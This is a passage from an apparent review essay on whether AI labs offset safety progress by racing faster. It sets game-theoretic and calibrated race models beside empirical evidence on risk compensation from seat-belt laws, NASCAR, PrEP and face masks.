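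For example, if each unit of capability above the threshold adds 0.9 points to the yearly risk, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible too, but the firms still have to coordinate on it.

### Going faster without more risk

Pacing firms respond to safety progress by speeding up. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they develop 60% faster. Firms in the safety-performance tradeoff model also used safety progress to build more capable systems, but they accepted some danger throughout. Pacing firms speed up only as far as the threshold, so the risk stays at zero.

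Firms that race are already at full speed, so they cannot speed up to offset any of the safety progress. If two firms start at the threshold and each unit above it adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk, racing gives a 20% chance of disaster within ten years when the rate of safety progress, g, is 0.5, and a 2% chance when it is 0.95. But if the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, faster safety progress does not lower the risk for firms that keep racing from the threshold.

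All this applies to progress that raises the threshold, whereas progress that makes it less dangerous to be above it has the opposite effect on the firms' incentives. At g = 0.5, if researchers cut the yearly risk from 8% to 3%, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Two firms that had been pacing in complete safety would start to race, with a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. In the extended 2013 model, making precautions less burdensome and making recklessness less dangerous also had opposite effects.

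The firms also need to know where the threshold is. If both overestimate it by one unit, they will set their pace one unit too high and face a yearly risk of 8% that they believe is zero.

A more basic limitation is that safety advances at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do. They cannot raise g by spending more on safety or lower it by spending less, so the model cannot represent crowding out. Safety research also continues at the same rate when the firms pause, although researchers may need the newest systems to study their dangers. If g fell whenever the firms slowed down, waiting would be less attractive. A model fitted to a forecast of AI takeoff goes further by letting the yield of safety work affect how fast developers race.

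### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at once. In practice, AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when the firm deploys it, and the model generates profit and risk only from then on. (This leaves out any danger from models that a company uses only internally.)

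The delay gives a firm time to race in secret. At g = 0.5, a firm that does so for two years gains one unit of capability on a pacing rival. The rival then starts racing too but cannot close the gap. In the version with a constant risk, the longest delay at which the firms can still pace is as follows.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing is possible |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
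| 6% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 8 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

These lengths depend on the example's numbers, but a longer delay always makes cheating more profitable. Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain. At g = 0.8, a yearly risk of 6% is enough to sustain it at any delay.

A firm may therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest it could do this through an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

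Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason for caution about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. In the moderate case, faster detection of a rival's stopping can at first make stopping harder, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

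### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players, such as the United States and China, are close to building artificial general intelligence, and each decides when to deploy it. If the system is safe, it is worth V in total. The player that deploys first gets most of this and its rival gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. Deployment costs I, and the chance that the system is safe is q. A player that deploys first expects

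(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

and a player whose rival deploys first expects

SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a player compares them, and the player prefers to deploy first whenever V is above

I / [(1 − 2S)q]

Suppose S = 0.1, I = 10, q = 0.5 and D = 100. Each player then wants to deploy first once V passes 25. At V = 50, deploying first gives −37.5 and letting the rival do it gives −47.5. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −487.5 and −497.5, and deploying first would still be better by 10.

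Deployment has a positive expected value for the player that deploys only if V is above 133. Tan calls the range from 25 to 133 the "suicide region", where each player deploys at an expected loss because it thinks the alternative is worse. A bigger catastrophe widens the region because it raises the value of V at which deployment breaks even, but not the value at which the players want to deploy.

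According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), the region exists if and only if D is greater than IS/[(1 − 2S)(1 − q)]. In the example, any D above 2.5 is enough. When the winner takes everything (S = 0), the region exists unless the system is certain to be safe.

### Faster safety learning and earlier deployment

In Tan's model, the chance that the system is safe grows with the time spent on safety research before deployment:

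q = 1 − exp(−λτ)

where τ is that time and λ is the safety learning rate. When λ rises, q is higher at every date. The system then doesn't need to be as valuable before the players want to deploy it, so they deploy earlier. Tan does not draw out this consequence, but it is easy to work through if V grows steadily.

Let V start at 5 and grow by 20% a year (continuously compounded), with S and I as before. If λ is 0.1, the players deploy after 7.7 years with a 46% risk of catastrophe. If researchers double λ, the risk after 7.7 years would be 21%, but the players deploy after 6.3 years, when the risk is 29%. The offset share is about 0.3.

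The offset is always partial in this version. At the moment of deployment, V multiplied by q must equal I/(1 − 2S), and safety research doesn't change that value. Earlier deployment means a lower V, so q has to be higher. But the players in the example still deploy at a loss. If D is 100, the first to deploy expects to lose 27 instead of 45.

The result holds only if safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. If the same research doubled both λ and the growth rate of V, the players would deploy in half the time and the risk would stay at 46%. Kapelko raises this problem for a proposed fund that would charge AI companies a fee for arranging cooperation between them and spend the money on alignment research. If enough of the money ends up improving capabilities, a bigger fund speeds up the race more than it improves safety.

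Enough safety progress would also eliminate the suicide region. In the example with D = 100, it disappears when q reaches about 98.8%, but only because the runner-up gets a share of the prize. As S approaches zero, the required q approaches 100%.

### The Saviour's Trap and warning shots

Tan then lets each player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. The expected losses from a catastrophe no longer cancel, because the player thinks a catastrophe is less likely if it deploys first. This adds

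D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

to its reason for going first. If D is 100 and a player puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 50%, the addition is 10. That is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so in a winner-takes-all race the player would want to go first at any positive V. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". If both players think this way, both hurry and both have less time for safety research. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified joining the race partly by the need to keep less careful rivals from leading it.

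The formula implies that sharing safety methods with a rival could weaken the trap. A safety advance that only one player had would strengthen its incentive to deploy first, but if the rival's chance also rose to 60%, that extra incentive would disappear.

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would persuade developers to slow down. A warning shot may convince them that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect when they deploy. If each believes itself to be the safer one, a larger D makes them hurry more. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led to new rules, such as requiring the first to deploy to post a large sum, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Only the first to deploy would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out.

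This is too pessimistic, because a warning shot could also show that systems are less likely to be safe than the players believed. If q drops from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the value at which they want to deploy doubles from 25 to 50, and they wait longer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster that raised the firms' estimate of the yearly risk from 3% to 8% would make pacing possible. The deterrent effect of a warning shot therefore depends partly on whether it changes beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe or only about its size.

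### Why the two papers disagree

The main difference is what happens when one player holds back. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now at the same level of risk, and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys yet. Tan defends this by saying the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is a given. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

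Suppose, in a variant of Tan's example, that when one player holds back, the rival deploys only with some probability. If the rival doesn't deploy either, both get zero. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out of the player's decision, and a bigger one deters deployment more. With V = 50 and D = 100, the player holds back if it thinks the probability of the rival deploying is below 79%. With D = 1,000, that threshold rises to 98%.

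Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back because a leader that slows down reduces the shared danger, at least until its rival catches up. Each firm can watch its rival and speed up again if the rival doesn't cooperate. The firms also have a completely safe path available, while in Tan's model some risk remains at every date. Falling a little behind costs them only some of their profit, but Tan's players expect the loser to get almost nothing, so any delay looks dangerous to them.

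In the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar, but firms may also hold back too much to learn from a rival's experience.

Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit better than Tan's when companies release a series of models and compete for customers. Tan's are closer to a final contest in which the players expect the next system to decide the outcome. A race could begin as the first kind and turn into the second. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush in the early stages, since a leader that knows its rival is years away can take its time over safety. But near the end, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might then deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends combining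 monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, the suicide region disappears if the runner-up gets about 45% of the prize.

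## A race model fitted to a forecast of AI takeoff

The offset shares in earlier sections come from examples with numbers chosen for convenience. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan instead takes the length and danger of the race from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan models three racing labs. When their safety research becomes more productive, they speed up enough to lose 26–34% of the safety gain. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the result depends heavily on some of them.

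### Compute, capability and two kinds of danger

Each lab divides its compute between capability research (a share x), safety research (a share s) and serving customers. At what the paper calls full speed, x is 50%, s is 5% and customers get the other 45%. A lab's total compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does.

The takeoff period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed this takes 18 months. The second half of the rise happens in the last three months, because better AI speeds up AI research. Halving x delays the finish by only four months, to 22 months, partly because research speed depends on the square root of the compute, and partly because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

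The hazard, λ, is the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of capability gain] × exp(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a system of capability F in use. It builds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. Going from one level to the next adds the same step hazard whether it takes a week or a year, unless safety knowledge grows in the meantime.

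Safety knowledge, S, lowers both hazards. A lab that uses 5% of its compute for safety gains 0.086 units of S a month. After a year, both hazards are from then on 36% of what they would have been.

A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it is exposed to the state hazard for more months. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even labs that coordinated would have no reason to slow down.

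The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

### What makes a lab race

The model has N labs, with three in the baseline. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. In the baseline, Π is 3B, so π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half.

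Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by exp(κ), where κ is the decisiveness of the contest. With κ = 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs were level. The labs discount the future at a rate r of 0.25% a month.

Let V be the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. If a single lab delays by a month, total hazard falls by only V/N, because that lab accounts for only one Nth of it. The delay costs the lab r in discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of the prize, both as proportions of its expected payoff. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition for accepting the delay:

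V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the baseline, the right side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. At that point, if one lab delays by a month, total hazard falls by 2.75 percentage points, which equals the lab's combined loss of 0.25% from waiting and 2.5% from its weaker position.

Under a common rule that set one research share for every lab, the whole of V would count, and the prize would not matter because one of the labs wins it in any case. A month of delay would be worth accepting whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%. In the baseline, V falls as labs slow down, so labs slow down further when the minimum V they require is lower.

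| | Hurdle for a month of delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the hazard they create | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs race but speed does not help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The abstract emphasises the prize because removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But that figure applies only when the contest is removed first. If the labs already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest closes just 39% of the gap. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the hazard multiply each other's effects, so no single percentage describes how important either is.

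The common rule in the last row is close to a halt for almost six years, which one country may be unable to sustain alone. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. When Gan allows the common rule to add at most 12 months, the best result is 7.7% research and a 47% risk.

### More productive safety research

The offsetting results come from changing how much the labs learn from the same safety effort. The next table adds the takeoff periods implied by the paper's equations, and the offset shares.

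| Productivity of safety research | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk at unchanged speed | Actual risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times baseline | 95% | 14.6 months | 85.7% | 89.1% | −0.32 |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 16.9 months | 63.0% | 66.1% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 15.6 months | 51.1% | 59.1% | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 95% | 14.6 months | 31.6% | 44.0% | 0.29 |

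(Gan puts the top of the range at 34% rather than 33%, presumably from unrounded figures.)

The offset is small because, when safety research is more productive, each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but there is less hazard left to remove. At the racing speed these effects nearly cancel, so making safety research 10% more productive lowers V, the value of a month of delay, by only 2%. The labs therefore have only slightly more reason to hurry. They respond with a large increase in research, but each extra unit of compute saves less time than the last. Raising research from 50% to 95% of compute saves less than three and a half months.

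At twice the baseline productivity, the labs have taken all the compute they can from their customers, so they can no longer respond to further progress by going faster. Trammell's ceiling on capability has the same effect.

In the first row, safety research becomes less productive and, surprisingly, the labs go to full speed instead of slowing down to compensate. They now learn too little from a month of delay to justify falling behind. Their response makes the setback worse, so the offset share is negative. At half the baseline productivity, the paper's search finds no equilibrium in which all the labs behave alike.

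In this model, the labs speed up whether safety research gets better or worse. The baseline happens to lie near the point where V is highest at the racing speed, so a change in either direction lowers V. This results from the chosen numbers and may not hold for a real race.

Labs under a common rule also respond to safety progress. When productivity rises by a quarter, the best common research share rises from 0.06% to 0.22%, and the risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. By the paper's equations, the risk would have fallen to about 3.2% if the research share had not changed, so the offset share is roughly 0.6. This is more than twice the offset share in the race, although the changes in risk are much smaller in percentage points. The offset share is larger because coordinated labs were holding back much more, which left them more room to increase research.

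### Making labs spend more on safety

Regulators might instead require the labs to do more safety research, which works in the same way but with diminishing returns. Half of baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5% to 10% makes learning 1.2 times as fast, and raising it from 5% to 25% makes it 1.6 times as fast. The paper does not report the risk if research stays unchanged, but the learning formula can be used to calculate it.

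| Safety share | Research share | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Actual risk | Offset share | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | – | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 0.25 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 0.26 | 4.1% |

In the last row the labs stop serving customers altogether, since safety and capability research use up all the compute.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would prevent this by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. In Gan's model, limiting every lab to 5% capability research lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, even if safety research stays at 5%. Adding the 25% safety requirement lowers it to about 12%. The safety requirement is therefore much more effective when combined with a limit on capability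 research. The 12% is probably optimistic, because the AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to advance capabilities by as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would.

### Lowering the danger directly

All the safety progress considered so far has been in learning. Researchers might instead find a way to make every system a little less dangerous at once, lowering the state hazard and the step hazard by the same proportion. Gan does not consider this case, but the paper's figures are enough to work it out.

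| Fall in hazard | Research share | Risk at unchanged speed | Actual risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 7.6% | 75% | 72% | 77% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 95% | 67% | 74% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 57% | 0.3 |

The smallest improvement raises the risk. When hazard falls by 7.6%, the value of a month falls by the same percentage at every speed. At 50% research, that value is now below the 8.3% hurdle, so the labs speed up until it returns to the hurdle at 75% research. Larger improvements push the labs to the 95% limit. Once they are there, further improvements reduce the risk, which returns to its starting level when hazard has fallen by about 18%.

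Even within this model, the 26–34% figure therefore applies only to progress that makes waiting more informative. When progress directly reduces danger, much more of its benefit can be offset. The same contrast appeared in the extended 2013 model and in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### The number of labs

If the labs divide a fixed total hazard among themselves, adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab is responsible for a smaller fraction of the hazard, so it ignores more of the benefit of slowing down, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, equal to a third of the baseline total, a lab's share of responsibility for its own danger stays the same, and the only change is the extra rival. The next table shows the results of the paper's equations for both cases, with the sizes of Π and B fixed.

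| Labs | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Research share | Risk | Hurdle, each lab adds hazard | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% | 35% | 87% |

When each lab adds hazard, four labs are slightly more careful than three because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. The risk still rises because one more lab could cause a catastrophe. The paper confirms that risk rises with each added lab from one to five, but only for its own calibration. In both cases a new lab brings its own compute, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model more firms share a fixed pool.

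### One lab's restraint

Suppose one of the three labs commits to a slower pace and its rivals then choose their best responses.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Risk | Risk if all three adopted the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |

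A lab that slows to the coordinated pace achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own lower hazard. The risk would have been 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, but they also slow down, which lowers it to 57%.

Rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is below N(N − 2) times B, and by slowing down if it is above. With three labs, this threshold is 3B, which is the baseline prize, so a very small act of restraint in the baseline has no effect on the rivals.

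These results only partly support Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. In the model, one lab's restraint makes everyone safer, and the other labs don't rush to make up for it. But a lab that nearly stops gives up almost all chance of winning the prize, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth under the paper's formula. Slowing to 10% research lowers the payoff by only about 2%, because a better chance of survival nearly makes up for the lower chance of winning. A lab that cared slightly more about catastrophe than the formula assumes might well choose to slow down that much.

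### Publishing every finding

In the paper's model, complete openness would slow the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and finish at the same time. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize.

Publication would also remove the hazard externality. Under publication, a lab that does more research brings every lab's finish forward slightly and raises the common hazard correspondingly. The lab weighs these two effects in the same proportion as under a common rule, so the labs' average research share falls to 0.06%.

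This is compatible with the 2013 model, in which openness often makes a race more dangerous. Openness in that model only reveals who is ahead, whereas full publication leaves nobody with a lead to defend.

Actual releases would fall well short of this. Even a short delay before publication gives a lab a head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again. Published findings would also reach foreign labs, which the model leaves out. Openness could therefore end the race among one country's labs while intensifying their race with labs abroad.

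### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

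The companies have since agreed to set up their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

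Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its research share and doesn't change what the lab gains from speed. The accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. But even if audits raised every lab's safety share fivefold, to 25%, the labs would race faster and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not limit the labs' speed.

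The model gives audits no way to affect speed, so its conclusion about speed is close to an assumption. In practice, an auditor might persuade a board to postpone a training run, or show a lab that its systems are more dangerous than it thought. The model also leaves out the quality of the audits, and the accord does not require the companies to publish the results. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings could lead to a common rule on speed, although that would raise competition-law questions. The paper is more convincing as a warning about what the accord leaves out than as a forecast of its effects.

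### How much depends on the calibration

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies all come from one case that AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example". It said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

The estimate of how fast safety research works has an even weaker basis. In the example, the risk falls to around 40% under a regime in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan instead assigns that 40% to a 12-month pause in compute growth at the start of takeoff, and uses it to calculate how much a month of safety research must achieve. If the pause left a risk above about 49%, no value of κ would make the labs choose 50% research.

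The paper assumes that labs race at 50% and then finds the κ that produces that share, so the 50% is not a prediction of the model. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start is worth to an AI lab, and the results are sensitive to it. Halving κ lowers research to 8% and the risk to 49%, while doubling it raises them to 95% and 81%.

The paper also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25%. At that risk, the labs' hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's instead of 33 times, and coordination lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest matters less, as removing it closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second.

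The labs offset safety progress to nearly the same extent as before, because the paper refits κ so that they again start at 50% research. If safety research became 1.25 times as productive, the risk would fall to about 19% with the labs' speed unchanged, but only to about 20% once they adjusted it. The offset share is between 0.2 and 0.3 across the same range of improvements as before.

The fit fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push the labs beyond 50% research, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5–10%, though Gan points out that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall estimate.

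Short takeoffs cause a similar failure. If the same total danger falls within fewer months, each month spent at a given level is more dangerous, and a lab avoids more danger by hurrying. The value of a month drops, and with a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the 95% limit from the start, so they cannot offset safety progress by speeding up.

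Labs in the model also keep the same research share throughout, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time. At full speed, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, so a lab would do better to go fast early and slow down near the end. AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of policies that fix compute shares, because most of the extra time they provide comes early, when it is worth least.

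The model's most important omission for offsetting is that labs do not choose their own safety effort. They cannot respond to better safety research by reducing that effort, so the 26–34% includes no crowding out. Letting them choose would not fix this alone. The labs' payoffs exclude customers' payments, so each lab would move all its customers' compute into safety.

The learning formula shows how large the missing response could be. If safety research became 1.25 times as productive, a lab could cut its safety share from 5% to 1.8% and still learn as fast as before, which would undo the whole gain without any increase in speed. If productivity doubled, the lab could stop its own safety research entirely and still learn at least as fast as it did at the start.

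## How drivers, experimental subjects and AI firms behave

Gan's calibrated offset share of 26–34% describes how labs would respond if they maximised a particular payoff. Nobody appears to have measured the share for real AI firms, but researchers have measured similar responses in drivers, patients and people playing a simple AI race for small sums of money.

### Car safety rules and seat-belt laws

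Peltzman's 1975 study examined the first US car safety regulations, from 1966. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. Peltzman based his analysis on trends in published death figures and their relation to economic and other variables, according to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977).

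Peltzman's finding of no overall fall in deaths implies an offset share of about 1. He later told Chicago Booth Review that accidents had become more common but milder, leaving driver deaths unchanged. Robertson instead describes a shift in deaths from car occupants to people outside the car. Peltzman was more cautious in his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, also published in 1975, where he called the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

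Whether a study finds offsetting depends heavily on its estimate of deaths without the rules. If that estimate was 10% too low, a real saving of 10% would look like no saving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's model to richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were much larger. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most earlier tests had found offsetting, although these generally used aggregate data. In their own study, riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

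Seat-belt laws allow a better test because US states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They first estimated how much each kind of law increased belt use, then how that increase affected deaths. "Primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for another offence, raised it by about 11.

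Cohen and Einav looked for riskier driving by counting deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a careless driver can kill these people and a car's seat belts do not protect them. Greater belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. They found that primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%, again with no rise in other deaths in the main estimates. A few alternative calculations show a rise. For example, when they gave more populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from a secondary law to a primary one. The offset from seat-belt laws is therefore probably small, though perhaps not zero.

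Counting deaths outside the car also misses reckless driving that endangers only people in cars. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. If the whole gap came from riskier driving, the offset share would be between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the government may have overestimated how well belts work on real roads.

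### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing is a closer parallel to an AI race than ordinary traffic is, because drivers compete directly, and it is also easier to study. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel explains that he could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, made this comparison for NASCAR, the main US stock-car series. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that, in their results for 1972 to 1993, reckless driving rose by about 2% when cars became 10% safer, which was not enough to increase injuries. If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, they would fall to 0.90 × 1.02, or about 92% of their old level,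 and the offset share would be about 0.2.

A later analysis by Andrew Maness covers 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% for each 10% improvement in safety, which implies an offset share of up to about 0.3. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes the NASCAR evidence for "a large compensation effect" as especially strong. The evidence that drivers respond looks strong, but on these figures they offset only a fifth to a third of the improvement.

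These shares cover only the people the equipment protects. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and increased the risk to spectators and pit crews, who gained nothing from the drivers' better protection. This added risk to bystanders is a hazard externality, and a study of driver injuries alone would miss it.

Formula One drivers may have offset much more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 1. The response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in a driver's chance of dying if an accident occurred.

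Competition is a plausible reason why racing drivers seem to offset safety improvements more than ordinary motorists do, but these studies do not isolate its effect. Racing drivers also differ in skill and probably in their appetite for risk. A direct test would have to compare the same drivers with and without rivals.

### How delays and poor measures mislead

Some common methods cannot detect offsetting. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) gives the example of crash tests, which suggested that seat belts cut the risk of death by 45%. The tests fix the speed and conditions, so they cannot show whether a belted driver would have gone faster. Tests that compare one AI model with and without a safeguard have the same limitation, because they hold the developer's choice of model fixed.

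Police records cover real drivers, but only those who crash. Suppose that 100 crashes used to cause 10 deaths. A new device halves the chance of dying in a crash, but drivers take more risks in response and have 150 crashes, which cause 7.5 deaths. Deaths per crash have halved, but total deaths have fallen by only a quarter. The offset share is therefore 0.5, but a researcher who looks only at deaths per crash would estimate it as zero.

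Other methods can suggest offsetting where there is none. People are more likely to wear a seat belt when they expect danger, so a simple comparison may show more deaths where more people wear one. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of the earlier findings of offsetting, but the effect on deaths outside the car became insignificant once they accounted for this tendency.

Drivers can take time to adjust to a change in risk. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Deaths took two years to return to their old level. The change had made the roads feel more dangerous, so drivers took more care until they got used to it. Drivers may be just as slow to relax when a car becomes safer. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg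 and Dorn (2024) warn that studies of this anti-skid system have neglected slow adaptation and differences between drivers who choose the system and those who don't. Either omission might have inflated the measured benefit.

Medical studies have found similar delays. Some people who take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medication that prevents HIV infection, may use condoms less. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* notes that this response seems clearer in more recent studies, perhaps because more people now know how well PrEP works.

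Whether a study finds offsetting can also depend on whether it measures behaviour or outcomes. In a group of young men in Los Angeles, PrEP use was associated with an average of 2.5 more partners without condoms over six months, but not with an increase in gonorrhoea or chlamydia. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* also reports more frequent testing, which may have led to earlier treatment.

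The evidence on face masks is similarly mixed. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but at least as much in five of six field experiments.

One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not involved. Participants kept about their usual distance from people with masks and stood further away from people without them. The lack of a mask had made participants more careful, but a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that masks had made them careless.

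### An experimental AI race

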